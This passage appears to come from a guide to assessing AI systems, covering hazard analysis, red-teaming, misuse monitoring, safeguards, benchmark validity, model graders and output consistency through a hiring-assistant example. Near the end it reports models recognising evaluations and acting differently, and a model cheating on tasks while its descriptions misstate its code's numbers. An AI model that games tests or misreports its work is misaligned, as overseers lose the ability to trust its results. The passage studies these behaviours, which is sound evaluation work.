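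2. **Draw the control structure.** This shows who controls what, and what feedback they get. The personnel manager sets the minimum score, the assistant hides everyone below it, and the manager receives a monthly count of interviews.
3. **Look for unsafe control actions.** An action may be missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or too short. In January, 900 people apply and the manager raises the minimum from 50 to 65. Applications fall in March, but the manager leaves it at 65.
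4. **Ask why they would happen.** The monthly count leaves out the hidden applicants, so the manager has no sign that the minimum is now too high.

A HAZOP of the recruiter's step would miss this, because the recruiter never sees the hidden applicants. The remedy, also outside the model, could be for someone to read a sample of hidden CVs every month.

Hong and colleagues tried STPA on a chatbot that recommends hiking trails, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to do much of the listing. They identified 20 stakeholder groups, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. They said they would not otherwise have anticipated the hazard that the chatbot could send walkers into ecologically sensitive areas or dangerous conditions. The model analysed all the losses in a few minutes for under $2. Each analysis in *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), done by hand, took the lead author 10 to 12 hours.

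The length of the list is a problem. Hong and colleagues designed controls for only three of the 50 hazards, and they describe how quickly the analysis became unmanageable. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied STPA to a published safety argument for advanced AI and also found causes that less structured methods may miss. Neither study measured how many of the hazards would have harmed anyone.

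Language models are better at adding to lists of possible failures than at judging them. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, models suggested 79 ways for radiotherapy-planning software to fail that earlier analyses had not included. Three counted as high-risk, all concerning unclear roles and accountability. But when models carried out a whole HAZOP in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were semantically valid, so someone who knows the process has to throw most of them out.

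AI-assisted safety tools can also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to these tools and finds, for example, that one might email a report before its errors are resolved.

### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, people or software deliberately try to make a working system cause harm. Testers of the hiring assistant might try to raise an applicant's score without improving their qualifications, obtain another applicant's address, or get the assistant to rank existing staff for dismissal.

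Experts can follow up an odd result for days and find failures that nobody has described before, but they are expensive and can't repeat a test thousands of times. Automated attackers can run that many tests, which makes them useful for comparing versions of a model, though they tend to produce variations on what their designers already know. OpenAI used an automated attacker to test GPT-6 Astra's resistance to hidden instructions, and experts to test whether the model could break into hardened software.

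A red team has to find out whether a model will attempt something harmful and whether it can succeed. The British and American AI institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But it failed all 41 tasks involving flaws in V8, a component of Chrome, whereas the strongest comparison models solved 20 on average. Because K3's abilities were limited, its weak safeguards mattered less than they would in a stronger successor.

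*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* also has teams write down a prediction, with a confidence level, before each red-team result arrives. If a provider was 90% sure that its assistant would ignore hidden text and was wrong, it has reason to doubt its other predictions too.

Red-teaming is poor at finding careless misuse, because a tester who is trying to break the assistant doesn't behave like a tired recruiter. It also doesn't show how often a failure will happen, only that it is possible.

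### What real use reveals

After release, the provider can look for uses that nobody predicted. Reading customers' conversations would invade their privacy, so some developers have a language model summarise each one, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. For the hiring assistant, a group labelled "comparing current employees" would be an early sign that managers were using it for layoffs.

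This method misses anything that happens outside the conversation, such as a recruiter rejecting applicants without reading their applications. It may also miss misuse that is too rare to form a group.

A provider can also check each request against the intended purpose. Tirupathi and colleagues, who built the IBM prototype described earlier, tested this on artificial requests about software development. Their best detector classified 86% of the requests correctly, and another classified only 66% correctly. When they simply prompted a model to judge whether each request was relevant, it labelled them all relevant.

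Even a detector with 86% accuracy produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose 200 of 20,000 requests to the hiring assistant are off-purpose, and the detector is equally accurate on off-purpose and legitimate requests. It would catch 172 of the 200 but also flag 2,772 legitimate requests, so only about 6% of its alerts would be correct. Staff who have to check about 17 alerts to find one real case may soon stop checking carefully.

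OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers also publish threat reports about accounts they have banned for misuse such as scams or influence campaigns. These reports can show how organised groups combine a model with other tools, which no single conversation would reveal. But they cover only the cases that a company detected and chose to publish, so a rise in bans may reflect better detection rather than more misuse.

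Incident databases collect cases from many companies, which helps a provider whose own product is new. But they depend largely on what people notice and report, so a chatbot that insults a customer is more likely to be recorded than a screening tool that underrates job applicants with career breaks.

Complaints have the same bias towards visible failures. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected 28,058 posts and 348,231 comments from 51 Reddit communities, covering seven families of chatbots from November 2022 to June 2025. Removing irrelevant, duplicate and very short items left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. They used the language model GPT-4.1-mini to sort the reported problems into the seven qualities in NIST's framework.

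Of the 32,302 links between a chatbot and a type of risk, 58% concerned validity and reliability, 16% accountability and transparency, 9% security and resilience, 6% safety, 5% fairness, 4% privacy and 1% explainability.

The smaller shares are uncertain because the model disagreed with human coders on 13% of a 200-item sample, which is larger than the share of any of the last four categories. The ranking also depends on which problems users can see. A false answer is often obvious, but someone who receives a biased answer usually can't compare it with what others received. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that Reddit users are not typical of all users. For the hiring assistant, recruiters' complaints would be an even worse guide, because the applicants, who have the most to complain about, never see their scores.

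### How much does a clean test show?

Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials and the system never fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is about three divided by the number of clean trials. A chatbot with a million comparable conversations a day could pass this test and still fail 1,000 times a day. Testers would need about three million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure a day.

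The same result is much more reassuring for a small product. If 200 applications a year contain hidden instructions, a rate of 0.1% means one successful attack every five years.

People who deliberately misuse a system can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of working, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation requires independent trials. If the testers wrote 30 requests and had software reword each one 100 times, the variants of each request may well succeed or fail together. The test would then be closer to 30 trials than 3,000, with an upper bound of about 10%.

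The bound also applies only to the mix of conversations that the testers sampled. Suppose a chatbot fails in 5% of very long conversations, which make up 2% of real use, and never fails in short ones. Its overall failure rate is 0.1%, or 1,000 failures a day at the same volume. Testers who try only short conversations will see no failures in 3,000 trials or in three million, so running more trials tightens the bound without correcting the sample.

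A provider can reduce this problem after release by drawing its tests from real use, including enough cases from small groups. Before release it has to guess the mix of cases, and it has few things to base that guess on other than the lists of people and pressures.

### Which controls work at which stage?

A provider can act against misuse at any point from the training data to the instructions for use. Which measures work depends partly on whether people can download the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and run the model on their own machines. If they can, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026).

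| Control | Main cost | Does it still work on a downloaded model? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Legitimate users lose the ability too | Mostly, unless someone trains the ability back in |
| Refusal training | Wrongful refusals | Only until someone trains it away |
| Input and output filters | Wrongful refusals, computing power | No, users can leave them out |
| Account limits | Delays for heavy users | No |
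| Interface design | Users' time | No, users can build their own interface |
| User instructions | Little | Only if people choose to follow them |

**Filtering training data.** Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is a rare case in which a developer published results with and without a control. The company had noticed the model getting better at hacking during training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), it traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both before releasing the weights, but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

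It then tested whether the model could exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts. The released version failed twice as often but still solved 81%.

*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, K3, scored 33.3%. The new training would have added 57 percentage points, but the filtering removed about a sixth of that gain. It probably removed so little because hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, and a model that can find bugs to fix can often find bugs to exploit.

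Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It reports that DeepSeek's rival open model scored 85.7%, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above that model to below it. An attacker can download DeepSeek's model instead, so the cuts prevent little misuse unless other developers make them too. They also leave defenders with a weaker tool for checking their own old software.

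Developers can use refusal training to teach a model to decline harmful requests while leaving its abilities intact. Astra refused far more cyberattack requests than its predecessor, but the case of K3 shows that safeguards can also do very little. Refusal training can also make a model decline legitimate requests. For example, an assistant trained to avoid talk of drug overdoses might decline to score an emergency nurse's CV, and the nurse would lose an interview as a result.

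**Input and output filters** are separate models that check what users send to a language model and what it produces. In early 2025, Anthropic tested such filters on 10,000 artificial attack prompts, and the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The share of ordinary users' requests that were refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and the computation required rose by about 24%.

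If that increase is real and a million conversations a day include 100 serious attacks, the filters would stop about 82 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and wrongly refuse about 3,800 harmless requests, or 46 for each attack stopped. Those refusals are easy to justify if the attacks could help someone make a biological weapon, but much harder to justify if the attacks would only produce rude text.

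Limiting how much each account can do can reduce misuse even when nobody has detected it. If each recruiter can download 50 applicant profiles a day, a thief with one stolen password needs 400 days to take 20,000, which gives the employer time to notice. The cap would also slow down a recruiter with a legitimate reason to download more. Limiting accounts to paying users helps less if the people misusing the system are willing to pay, as with Grok's image tool.

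**Interface design.** The disabled "reject" button prevented most unread rejections in the illustrative example. Asking users to confirm every action works less well, because people who see too many prompts get used to approving them (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, proposes fixed rules outside the model that block some actions, require others, allow safe ones automatically and ask the user only about the rest.

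In one example, an assistant that reschedules meetings accidentally reveals a colleague's medical appointment in an email. Researchers described the assistant and its rules in a formal language and had software search every sequence of actions up to a set length. Without the rules, the search quickly found leaks of private data. With the rules, it found none, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings.

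A rule like this prevents leaks entirely if someone has labelled the private data correctly, whereas a filter only makes them less likely. Such a rule could enforce the hiring assistant's limit to people who have applied for an open vacancy. No wording of the request would bypass it, but a determined manager could still invent a vacancy and enter existing staff as applicants.

**User instructions** take almost no effort to provide and can help people who misuse a system by accident. For example, a recruiter may not know that scores from different vacancies aren't comparable until they read it in the instructions. Instructions do little to stop people who knowingly break the rules or are in too much of a hurry to follow them.

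Providers usually combine several controls, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) argues that separate defences rarely combine well. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their errors were unrelated, but could still miss nearly 10% if the same disguise fools both. A filter and a download cap are a better pair than two filters, because the cap still limits an attacker whose wording gets past the filter.

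## Do the tests measure what they claim to measure?

A provider can run a test correctly and still learn little from it. If the hiring assistant's test set contains only neat, single-column CVs, a low error rate does not show whether the PDF reader can read two-column ones. Psychologists developed most methods for checking whether a test is valid, because they had to measure qualities such as personality that nobody can observe directly.

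### Concept, outcome and setting

Construct validity concerns whether a test captures the concept behind it. Suppose the provider says the assistant's score measures how well an applicant's skills and experience fit the vacancy. To check this, it could ask experienced recruiters to rate 300 CVs against written criteria, without seeing the scores, and see whether scores and ratings rise and fall together (convergent validity). The scores should also be unrelated to anything irrelevant to fit (discriminant validity). If they correlate at 0.5 with the recruiters' ratings but at 0.7 with the length of the CV, where 1 is a perfect correlation, the score looks more like a measure of length than of fit. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to 56 tests of AI models.

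Criterion validity concerns whether the score predicts the outcome that matters, here job performance. Supervisors' ratings a year after hiring are the obvious measure, but employers have these only for people they hired, most of whom had high scores. This can make a good assistant look poor at predicting performance. If the correlation between score and performance is 0.5 among all applicants, and an employer hires the top-scoring tenth, the correlation among those hired is only about 0.23 (assuming both follow a bell curve). Statisticians can correct for this, but the correction assumes that the same pattern holds for people with low scores, which is what the provider needs to find out. Better data would come from employers who interview a random sample of low-scoring applicants, using interviewers who have not seen the scores.

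External validity concerns whether a result holds for other users and settings. A provider that has tested the assistant on office jobs at ten employers doesn't know how well the assistant scores applications from nurses, or from people writing in their second language. The provider needs results broken down by occupation, language and employer. It can also set aside one employer's applications while it adjusts the assistant, test on those, and repeat this for each employer.

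The assistant could pass the first check and fail the second. If recruiters' criteria predict performance poorly, a score that closely matches their ratings will also predict it poorly.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

Most published tests of language models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 of them and uses "construct validity" broadly, to include prediction and relevance to real settings as well.

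The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 experts excluded 77 by hand, leaving 445. For each remaining paper, a reviewer recorded what the benchmark was for, how its makers chose the tasks and scored the answers, and what they claimed to have shown.

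Almost every paper had a weakness somewhere. These were among the commonest:

- About 78% defined the concept they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is an example.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- At least 27% chose some of their tasks because the data were easy to get. A maths exam for students without calculators, for instance, uses convenient numbers, so a model's score on it won't predict how the model handles awkward ones.
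- Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid.

These percentages are approximate. When a second reviewer coded 46 of the papers again, average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which a software company choosing a model may well see more often than academic ones.

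Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations. Applied to the provider's own test of the hiring assistant, they might look like this:

| Recommendation | In the hiring assistant's test |
|---|---|
| Define the concept | Write down what "fit" includes and what it leaves out |
| Measure only that concept | Test the PDF reader separately, so that an unreadable file does not count as poor judgement |
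| Use representative tasks | Draw applications at random from every type of vacancy |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Disclose which CVs come from an older test |
| Prepare for contamination | Keep some applications away from the developers |
| Compare models statistically | Give a range with every error rate |
| Analyse the errors | Check whether wrong scores cluster among people with career breaks |
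| Justify the claim to validity | Explain why the result should carry over to real hiring |

### NIST's guidance on benchmarks and statistics

According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the first draft of AI 800-2, the American guidance on running benchmarks, came out on 30 January 2026 and comments closed on 31 March. No final version appears to have been published by early December.

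*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) describes a draft in which NIST asks evaluators to record what they are trying to measure and how they will use the results, and to state whether a benchmark measures that directly or is only a proxy. NIST also asks them to give confidence intervals and claim no more than their tests support. It considers automated benchmarks best for structured, stable tasks with verifiable answers, and less suitable for subjective tasks or those with a person in the loop. A benchmark could therefore show whether the hiring assistant extracts qualifications correctly, but not whether recruiters who use it interview the right people.

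Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that accuracy alone is not enough to judge AI agents, and points to a gap between agents' results on benchmarks and in deployment.

NAAIMES, a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, completed its own first guide in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is of limited help with validity because it leaves out both how to build an evaluation and how to interpret the results (NAAIMES, 2026).

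*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., February 2026), NIST's statistical guide AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is performance on all the similar questions the test could have included.

Suppose the hiring assistant scores 400 test applications and gets the same 360 right every time it is run, so its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%. But next year's applicants will send different CVs, and if the 400 were a random sample of such CVs, its generalized accuracy could be anywhere from about 87% to 93%. Even if one version of the assistant clearly scores higher than another on the test, therefore, that may not be good evidence that it will do better in use.

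Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical technique that estimates the ability of each language model and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, if model $i$ has ability $a_i$ and question $j$ has difficulty $d_j$, the probability $p_{ij}$ of a correct answer follows

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i - d_j$$

They tried this on 22 models and three benchmarks. The method gave narrower ranges for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it required more assumptions about the data. It also separated two kinds of error. A group of models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems and a set of logic problems, but NIST's *New Report* explains that their answers to any single problem were less consistent on the logic set. The provider would want to know this too, because an assistant that misjudges the same CVs every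 time needs a different fix from one that varies between runs.

This method can't correct for a badly chosen sample. If all 400 applications came from one bank, the range of 87% to 93% applies only to applications like that bank's.

### Test questions in the training data

A model trained on a test's questions may repeat memorized answers instead of working them out. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 283 benchmarks and names inflated scores from such contamination as one of three major problems.

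Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. When other researchers gave models new problems of a similar kind, scores dropped significantly, probably because the original problems were in the training data. The drop doesn't prove this, since the new problems might be harder. Testing people on both sets would help rule that out.

Contamination can be accidental, because developers collect huge amounts of text from the web, where benchmarks and discussions of them are easy to find. Even if the questions never enter the training data, developers who keep choosing whatever raises a benchmark score will gradually fit their methods to that benchmark.

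Private CVs are less likely than a public benchmark to be in the supplier's training data, but the second problem can easily affect the hiring assistant. Suppose the provider rewrites the assistant's instructions 40 times, checks each version on the same 400 applications and keeps the most accurate. Accuracy on those applications rises from 88% to 94%, but on 400 new ones it is only 89%, so most of the improvement came from fitting the instructions to the test.

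Models with internet access can also look up answers while taking a test, so NIST treats access as an especially important choice in AI 800-2. In July 2026, NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme will start with models that process images as well as text, so it won't replace the provider's own tests on CVs.

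### Models that grade other models

Exact answers are easy to score automatically, but much of what language models write has no single right answer. Evaluators often use another model to grade it, since having people read thousands of responses is slow and expensive. In Bean and colleagues' review, 17% of benchmarks used a model for at least some of the grading. Ni and colleagues note that early model graders agreed well with people overall, but warn that a model may favour writing that resembles its own.

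Suppose the hiring assistant writes a short explanation of each score, and the provider wants to know how often an explanation misstates the CV. A grading model checks 10,000 explanations and flags 600, or 6%. To find the true rate, the provider needs to know how often the grader is wrong. The grader's sensitivity, the share of faulty explanations it flags, is 0.80. Its specificity, the share of sound explanations it leaves unflagged, is 0.97.

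The flags include faulty explanations that the grader caught and sound ones that it flagged by mistake. If $\pi$ is the true rate of faulty explanations,

$$\text{observed rate} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity})$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.06 + 0.97 - 1}{0.80 + 0.97 - 1} = \frac{0.03}{0.77} \approx 3.9\%$$

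The grader flagged 600 explanations, of which 312 were faulty and 288, nearly half, were sound. It missed another 78 faulty ones, so about 390 explanations are faulty in total.

The correction becomes unreliable if the grader is hardly better than chance. Sensitivity and specificity then add up to about 1, so the bottom of the fraction is close to zero and small errors in the inputs produce huge errors in the result. The correction can also give impossible answers. The grader is expected to flag 3% of sound explanations by mistake, so if it had flagged only 2% of all explanations, the formula would give a true rate of about −1.3%.

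A more common problem is that the provider doesn't know the specificity precisely. If the figure of 0.97 comes from a test in which the grader wrongly flagged six of 200 sound explanations, the real share of false alarms could be from about 1% to 6.4%. The corrected rate could then be from zero to about 6%. In this example, testing the grader on more explanations known to be sound would help far more than grading another 10,000 explanations.

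The correction also assumes that the grader performs as well on the new material as it did when the provider checked it. This may be false after a change of model or language, or for one group of applicants. Suppose the grader's specificity is 0.97 in general but 0.93 for people with career breaks, whose histories take longer to explain. With the same true rate of 3.9% in both groups, it would flag 6% of explanations in general and nearly 10% for people with career breaks. The provider would then attribute the grader's bias to the assistant.

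Human checkers make mistakes too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reviewed runs in which automated graders had flagged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 model for cheating, and at first thought the graders were wrong. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model's descriptions of its solutions gave slightly different numbers from those in its code. A provider that evaluates a grader against hurried human judgements may therefore count correct flags as errors.

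### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use if something in the scenario reveals that it is a test. Car makers have deliberately programmed engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests, but a model's behavior may change without anyone intending it.

Models now very often raise the possibility that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended).

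That figure leaves very little evidence about how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, though it does not show that the model behaved any differently. In 1,000 such tests, the model would mention the possibility of a test in all but 40. Even if it behaved well in all 40, its true failure rate in cases like those could be as high as 7%. The 40 are also not a random sample, and the model may have recognised some of them as tests without saying so. A developer with these results can claim that the model behaves well when it thinks it may be in a test, but needs other evidence to claim the same about ordinary use.

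OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) directly compares tests with ordinary use, on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models studied did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for did change the results, in one direction when the description was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

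peralice found an effect in the more worrying direction. On a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, this fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's result, since the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures.

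If recognising a test can make a model look either better or worse, a provider cannot correct for this with a fixed safety margin. The hiring assistant's provider should be especially careful with invented CVs. A tidy CV with a textbook career break may look like a bias test, and the model may score it more carefully than it would a real one.

### Getting closer to real hiring

The simplest improvement is to build tests from real tasks. The provider can take past applications, replace the names and addresses, and send them through the whole product as if they were live. The test is then harder to recognise, and it includes scanned pages and odd layouts that invented cases could miss. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes NIST's August 2026 draft method for designing such tests, AI 200-2, which sets out four stages for building an assessment around an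 organisation's own objectives.

Someone outside the development team should hold some of the applications. Each time the developers adjust the assistant in response to a result from this held-out set, the set becomes a little less independent. The provider might therefore use it only once per release and replace part of it every year. The yearly replacement also helps when applicants change how they write CVs.

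Experts can check a sample of the automated grades, but a random sample is inefficient. In the example above, the 9,400 explanations that the grader did not flag include 78 faulty ones, so a recruiter who read 200 of the 9,400 at random would expect to find one or two. The provider can estimate the grader's sensitivity with less effort by planting known mistakes in sound explanations, though planted mistakes may be easier to spot than natural ones.

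Outside experts can also examine the tests themselves. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), by the research organisation Transluce, describes a six-week project inside OpenAI to find out how well the company's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. OpenAI doesn't rely on fixed tests alone, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) also covers simulated deployment, monitoring and adversarial audits.

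Field trials come closest to answering the question employers care about. An employer could hide the scores for a random half of its vacancies, have recruiters read every CV for those jobs, and then compare who gets interviews and how they perform between the two halves. This tests the recruiter and the assistant together, which no benchmark can do. NIST's ARIA programme is developing measures for such conditions, and its pilot combined expert annotation with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. The methods are still young, and NIST's report on the pilot lists capturing measurement uncertainty among the work still to do.

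The provider should list in the instructions, as limits on use, whatever it has not tested. An employer learns very little from "94% accurate", and would learn more from being told that the provider tested the assistant on 5,000 English-language applications for office jobs at 12 employers and has no results for nursing or warehouse work. The provider can also build this limit into the product, so that the assistant shows no score for untested types of vacancy.

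## How consistent is the system, and how is that improved?

An accuracy figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether the hiring assistant would give the same applicant the same score tomorrow. If an employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70, an applicant whose score varies between 66 and 74 gets an interview only by luck. Providers therefore need to measure consistency separately, although a perfectly consistent score can still be invalid.

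### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar source of inconsistency is the random sampling of tokens. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) repeated the same tasks and measured the gap between a model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. When OpenAI's GPT-4o received complete instructions in one message, the gap averaged 17.8 points out of 100 at a temperature of 1 and 2.8 points at a temperature of 0.

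Even at a temperature of zero, rounding can alter the result, because a server splits up long sums differently depending on how many customers' requests it is processing together. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the company sent a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at this setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A two-digit score leaves less room for such differences, but if an assistant writes out its reasons before the score, its reasons could differ between runs.

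Rewording a request usually lowers a model's performance slightly. When Laban and colleagues broke instructions into short statements and sent them as one bulleted list, models kept 95.1% of their original performance on average, though some smaller models kept only 86% to 92%.

Whether information appears in an earlier message or the current one can also affect a model's answers. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) told a small Google model that the user disliked a certain Pink Floyd album, then asked for the best album ever. The model still named that album in two of 50 runs at a temperature of 2 when the dislike was in an earlier message, but in none of 300 runs when the dislike and the question were in the same message.

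Performance falls much more when people give their instructions in pieces. Laban and colleagues took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving maths problems, and had a simulated user reveal one detail per message. Across 15 models, average performance fell by 39%. The good runs were only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to answer before they had all the details and then build on their own wrong answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. Setting the temperature to zero helped little here. GPT-4o still had a gap of about 30 points, probably because a small difference in an early reply affects everything after it.

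Newer models still do worse when instructions arrive gradually. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, though some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. All five models in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) also did worse. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) measured a smaller loss of 11.7% when ten models answered factual questions using document search, while variation between runs rose by 47%. Their tasks were different and several of the models were old or small, so the smaller loss is not evidence of progress.

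Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models can do the task but misread what users want. A training experiment by Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, fits this explanation. They trained each small model to imitate its own behaviour on complete instructions, without a stronger model as teacher, and the models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

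The hiring assistant mostly avoids the problem because it scores each CV in a single request. If the provider adds a chat window where recruiters can mention requirements one at a time, the safest design would collect the requirements and send them in a fresh request. On four of Laban and colleagues' tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59 points when details arrived in pieces, 77 when the user restated them all at the end of the same conversation, and 91 when it received the same list in a new conversation.

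Errors also build up over successive steps. *LLMs Lose ~25% of Document Content During Long Editing Sessions* (2026), a blog post about a Microsoft study of 19 models, reports that the best models lost about a quarter of a document's content over 20 successive edits. Most of the loss came from rare, very large failures, so an average of 75% retained can mean that many documents were intact and a few were ruined.

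### Four ways to measure it

The simplest measure is agreement across repeated runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, calculate it from the share of runs, $p$, in which a model succeeds at a task:

$$\text{consistency} = (2p-1)^2$$

A model that succeeds half the time gets an agreement score of 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time gets 0.64. A model that always fails gets 1, so the agreement score is of little use without the model's accuracy.

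Another approach is to count successes over $k$ runs. Suppose the assistant puts an applicant on the correct side of the 70-point threshold 90% of the time. The chance that it does so in all of eight runs is

$$0.9^8 \approx 43\%$$

If a system succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding in at least one of eight is $1-0.1^8$, or almost 100%. This measure, the chance of success in at least one of $k$ runs (pass@k), suits a programmer who can test each attempt and keep one that works. The chance of success in all $k$ runs (pass^k) is a better measure for hiring, because nobody knows which run was correct.

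Steps in a chain multiply in the same way. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole chain succeeds

$$0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$$

of the time. Both sums assume that failures are independent. They may not be. If the assistant always gets nine applicants in ten right and always gets the tenth wrong, it is still right 90% of the time, but all eight runs succeed for 90% of applicants instead of 43%. For the 20 steps, the assumption matters less. However the failures are related, the chain succeeds at least 80% and at most 99% of the time, so 82% is close to the worst case.

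Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its results. If the assistant is well calibrated, 80% of the scores it marks as "80% confident" are right. If it marks every score as "90% confident" and 90% of them are right, it is well calibrated, but its confidence ratings aren't useful. The provider therefore also needs to measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right scores from wrong ones.

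Worst-group performance is the result for whichever group fares worst. Suppose 95% of applicants stay on the same side of the threshold in five runs, but only 80% of those with career breaks do. The average doesn't show that results for applicants with career breaks depend much more on chance. But if there are many small groups, one will look bad by chance, so the provider needs enough applications from each.

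### Has reliability risen as fast as capability?

Rabanser and colleagues studied AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divided them into twelve metrics:

- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, take similar actions and use similar resources.
- **Robustness** covers how well performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the request.
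- **Predictability** covers calibration and discrimination.
- **Safety** covers how often an agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, and how serious the violations are.

This is broader than the ISO/IEC definition of reliability, which concerns performance under stated conditions.

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26.

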